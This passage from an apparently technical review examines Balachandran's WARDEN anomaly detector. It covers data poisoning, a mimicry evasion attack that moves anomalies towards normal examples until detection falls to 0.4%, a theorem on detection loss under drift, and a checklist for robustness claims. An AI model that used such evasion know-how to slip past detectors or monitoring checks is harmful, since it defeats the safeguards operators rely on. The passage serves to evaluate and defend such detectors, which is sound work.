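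Balachandran models the chance that the next addition is wrong as about a + bρ, where ρ is the share of the collection that is already wrong. The collection settles where this chance equals ρ, at a/(1 − b). The pooled measurements gave a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which puts the final share of wrong entries at about 91%. This agrees with the observed collapse, although Balachandran rounds the result up to complete poisoning.

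Leaving the detector unchanged did not solve the problem either. A threshold meant to flag 10% of normal inputs flagged 19.4% of those in the test data, because the normal data had drifted since training.

Balachandran's proposed detector, WARDEN, compares each new input with a fixed reserve of normal examples before adding it to the collection, and uses the same reserve to set its false-alarm rate. With 99 reserve examples, for instance, a detector could flag a new input that ranks among the ten most anomalous of the 100. A normal input from the same source as the reserve is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 10% chance of being flagged. An attacker cannot change this probability by altering the anomalies.

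A test of this guarantee moved every anomaly partway towards its nearest reserve example in feature space. The table shows WARDEN's results, averaged over 72 runs at each strength.

| Share of the distance moved | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The guarantee on false alarms held even though detection almost disappeared. It covers only normal inputs, which the attacker did not change, so even a detector that never flags anything would satisfy it.

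Detection failed because the anomalies came to resemble the fixed normal examples, which makes this an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack. WARDEN's collection contained no wrongly added inputs in any run where the anomalies had moved by 25% or more. When the anomalies had moved by 75%, the detector flagged them less than a tenth as often as it flagged normal inputs, presumably because the attack had made them look more typical than an average normal input.

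The study also proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable for any method that adjusts its threshold without labels. Suppose that 1,000 inputs arrive and 145 fall in a range that used to contain the most unusual 10% of normal inputs. All 1,000 could be normal if the data has drifted. The detector cannot distinguish that case from one in which 50 are anomalies scattered through that range and the other 950 are normal and contribute their usual 10%, or 95.

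If the detector may flag no more than 10% of normal inputs in the first case, it can flag at most 100 of the 145, so in the second case it catches only about 69% of the anomalies. Balachandran links this theorem to the fall to 0.4%, but the direct explanation is the mimicry. The theorem only limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case, and 69% is far above 0.4%.

The attack changed features directly, and Balachandran did not test attacks on the original inputs. The fractions in the table are also not an attack budget in any norm, so the results don't show how large a change to a photograph would be needed. The false-alarm guarantee requires new normal inputs to come from the same source as the reserve, and drift can violate this requirement.

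An operator can guard against outdated certificates by recording the threshold and reference data behind each one and recalculating it after every update.

### A checklist for robustness claims

- **Target:** Does the guarantee limit missed anomalies, false alarms or both?
- **Usefulness:** How many unaltered anomalies does the detector catch, and is its certified AUROC above the 50% that a constant score achieves?
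- **Meaning:** Could a change within the certified radius turn a normal input into a harmful one?
- **Coverage:** Which kinds of anomaly did the test include, what was the worst result, and can a real attacker choose a different kind?
- **Calculation:** Is L a proven upper bound for the finished network, including preprocessing and rounding?
- **Attack:** Did anyone attack the finished program inside its certified radius?
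- **Updates:** Are the threshold and reference data still the ones used for the certificate, and who can change them?
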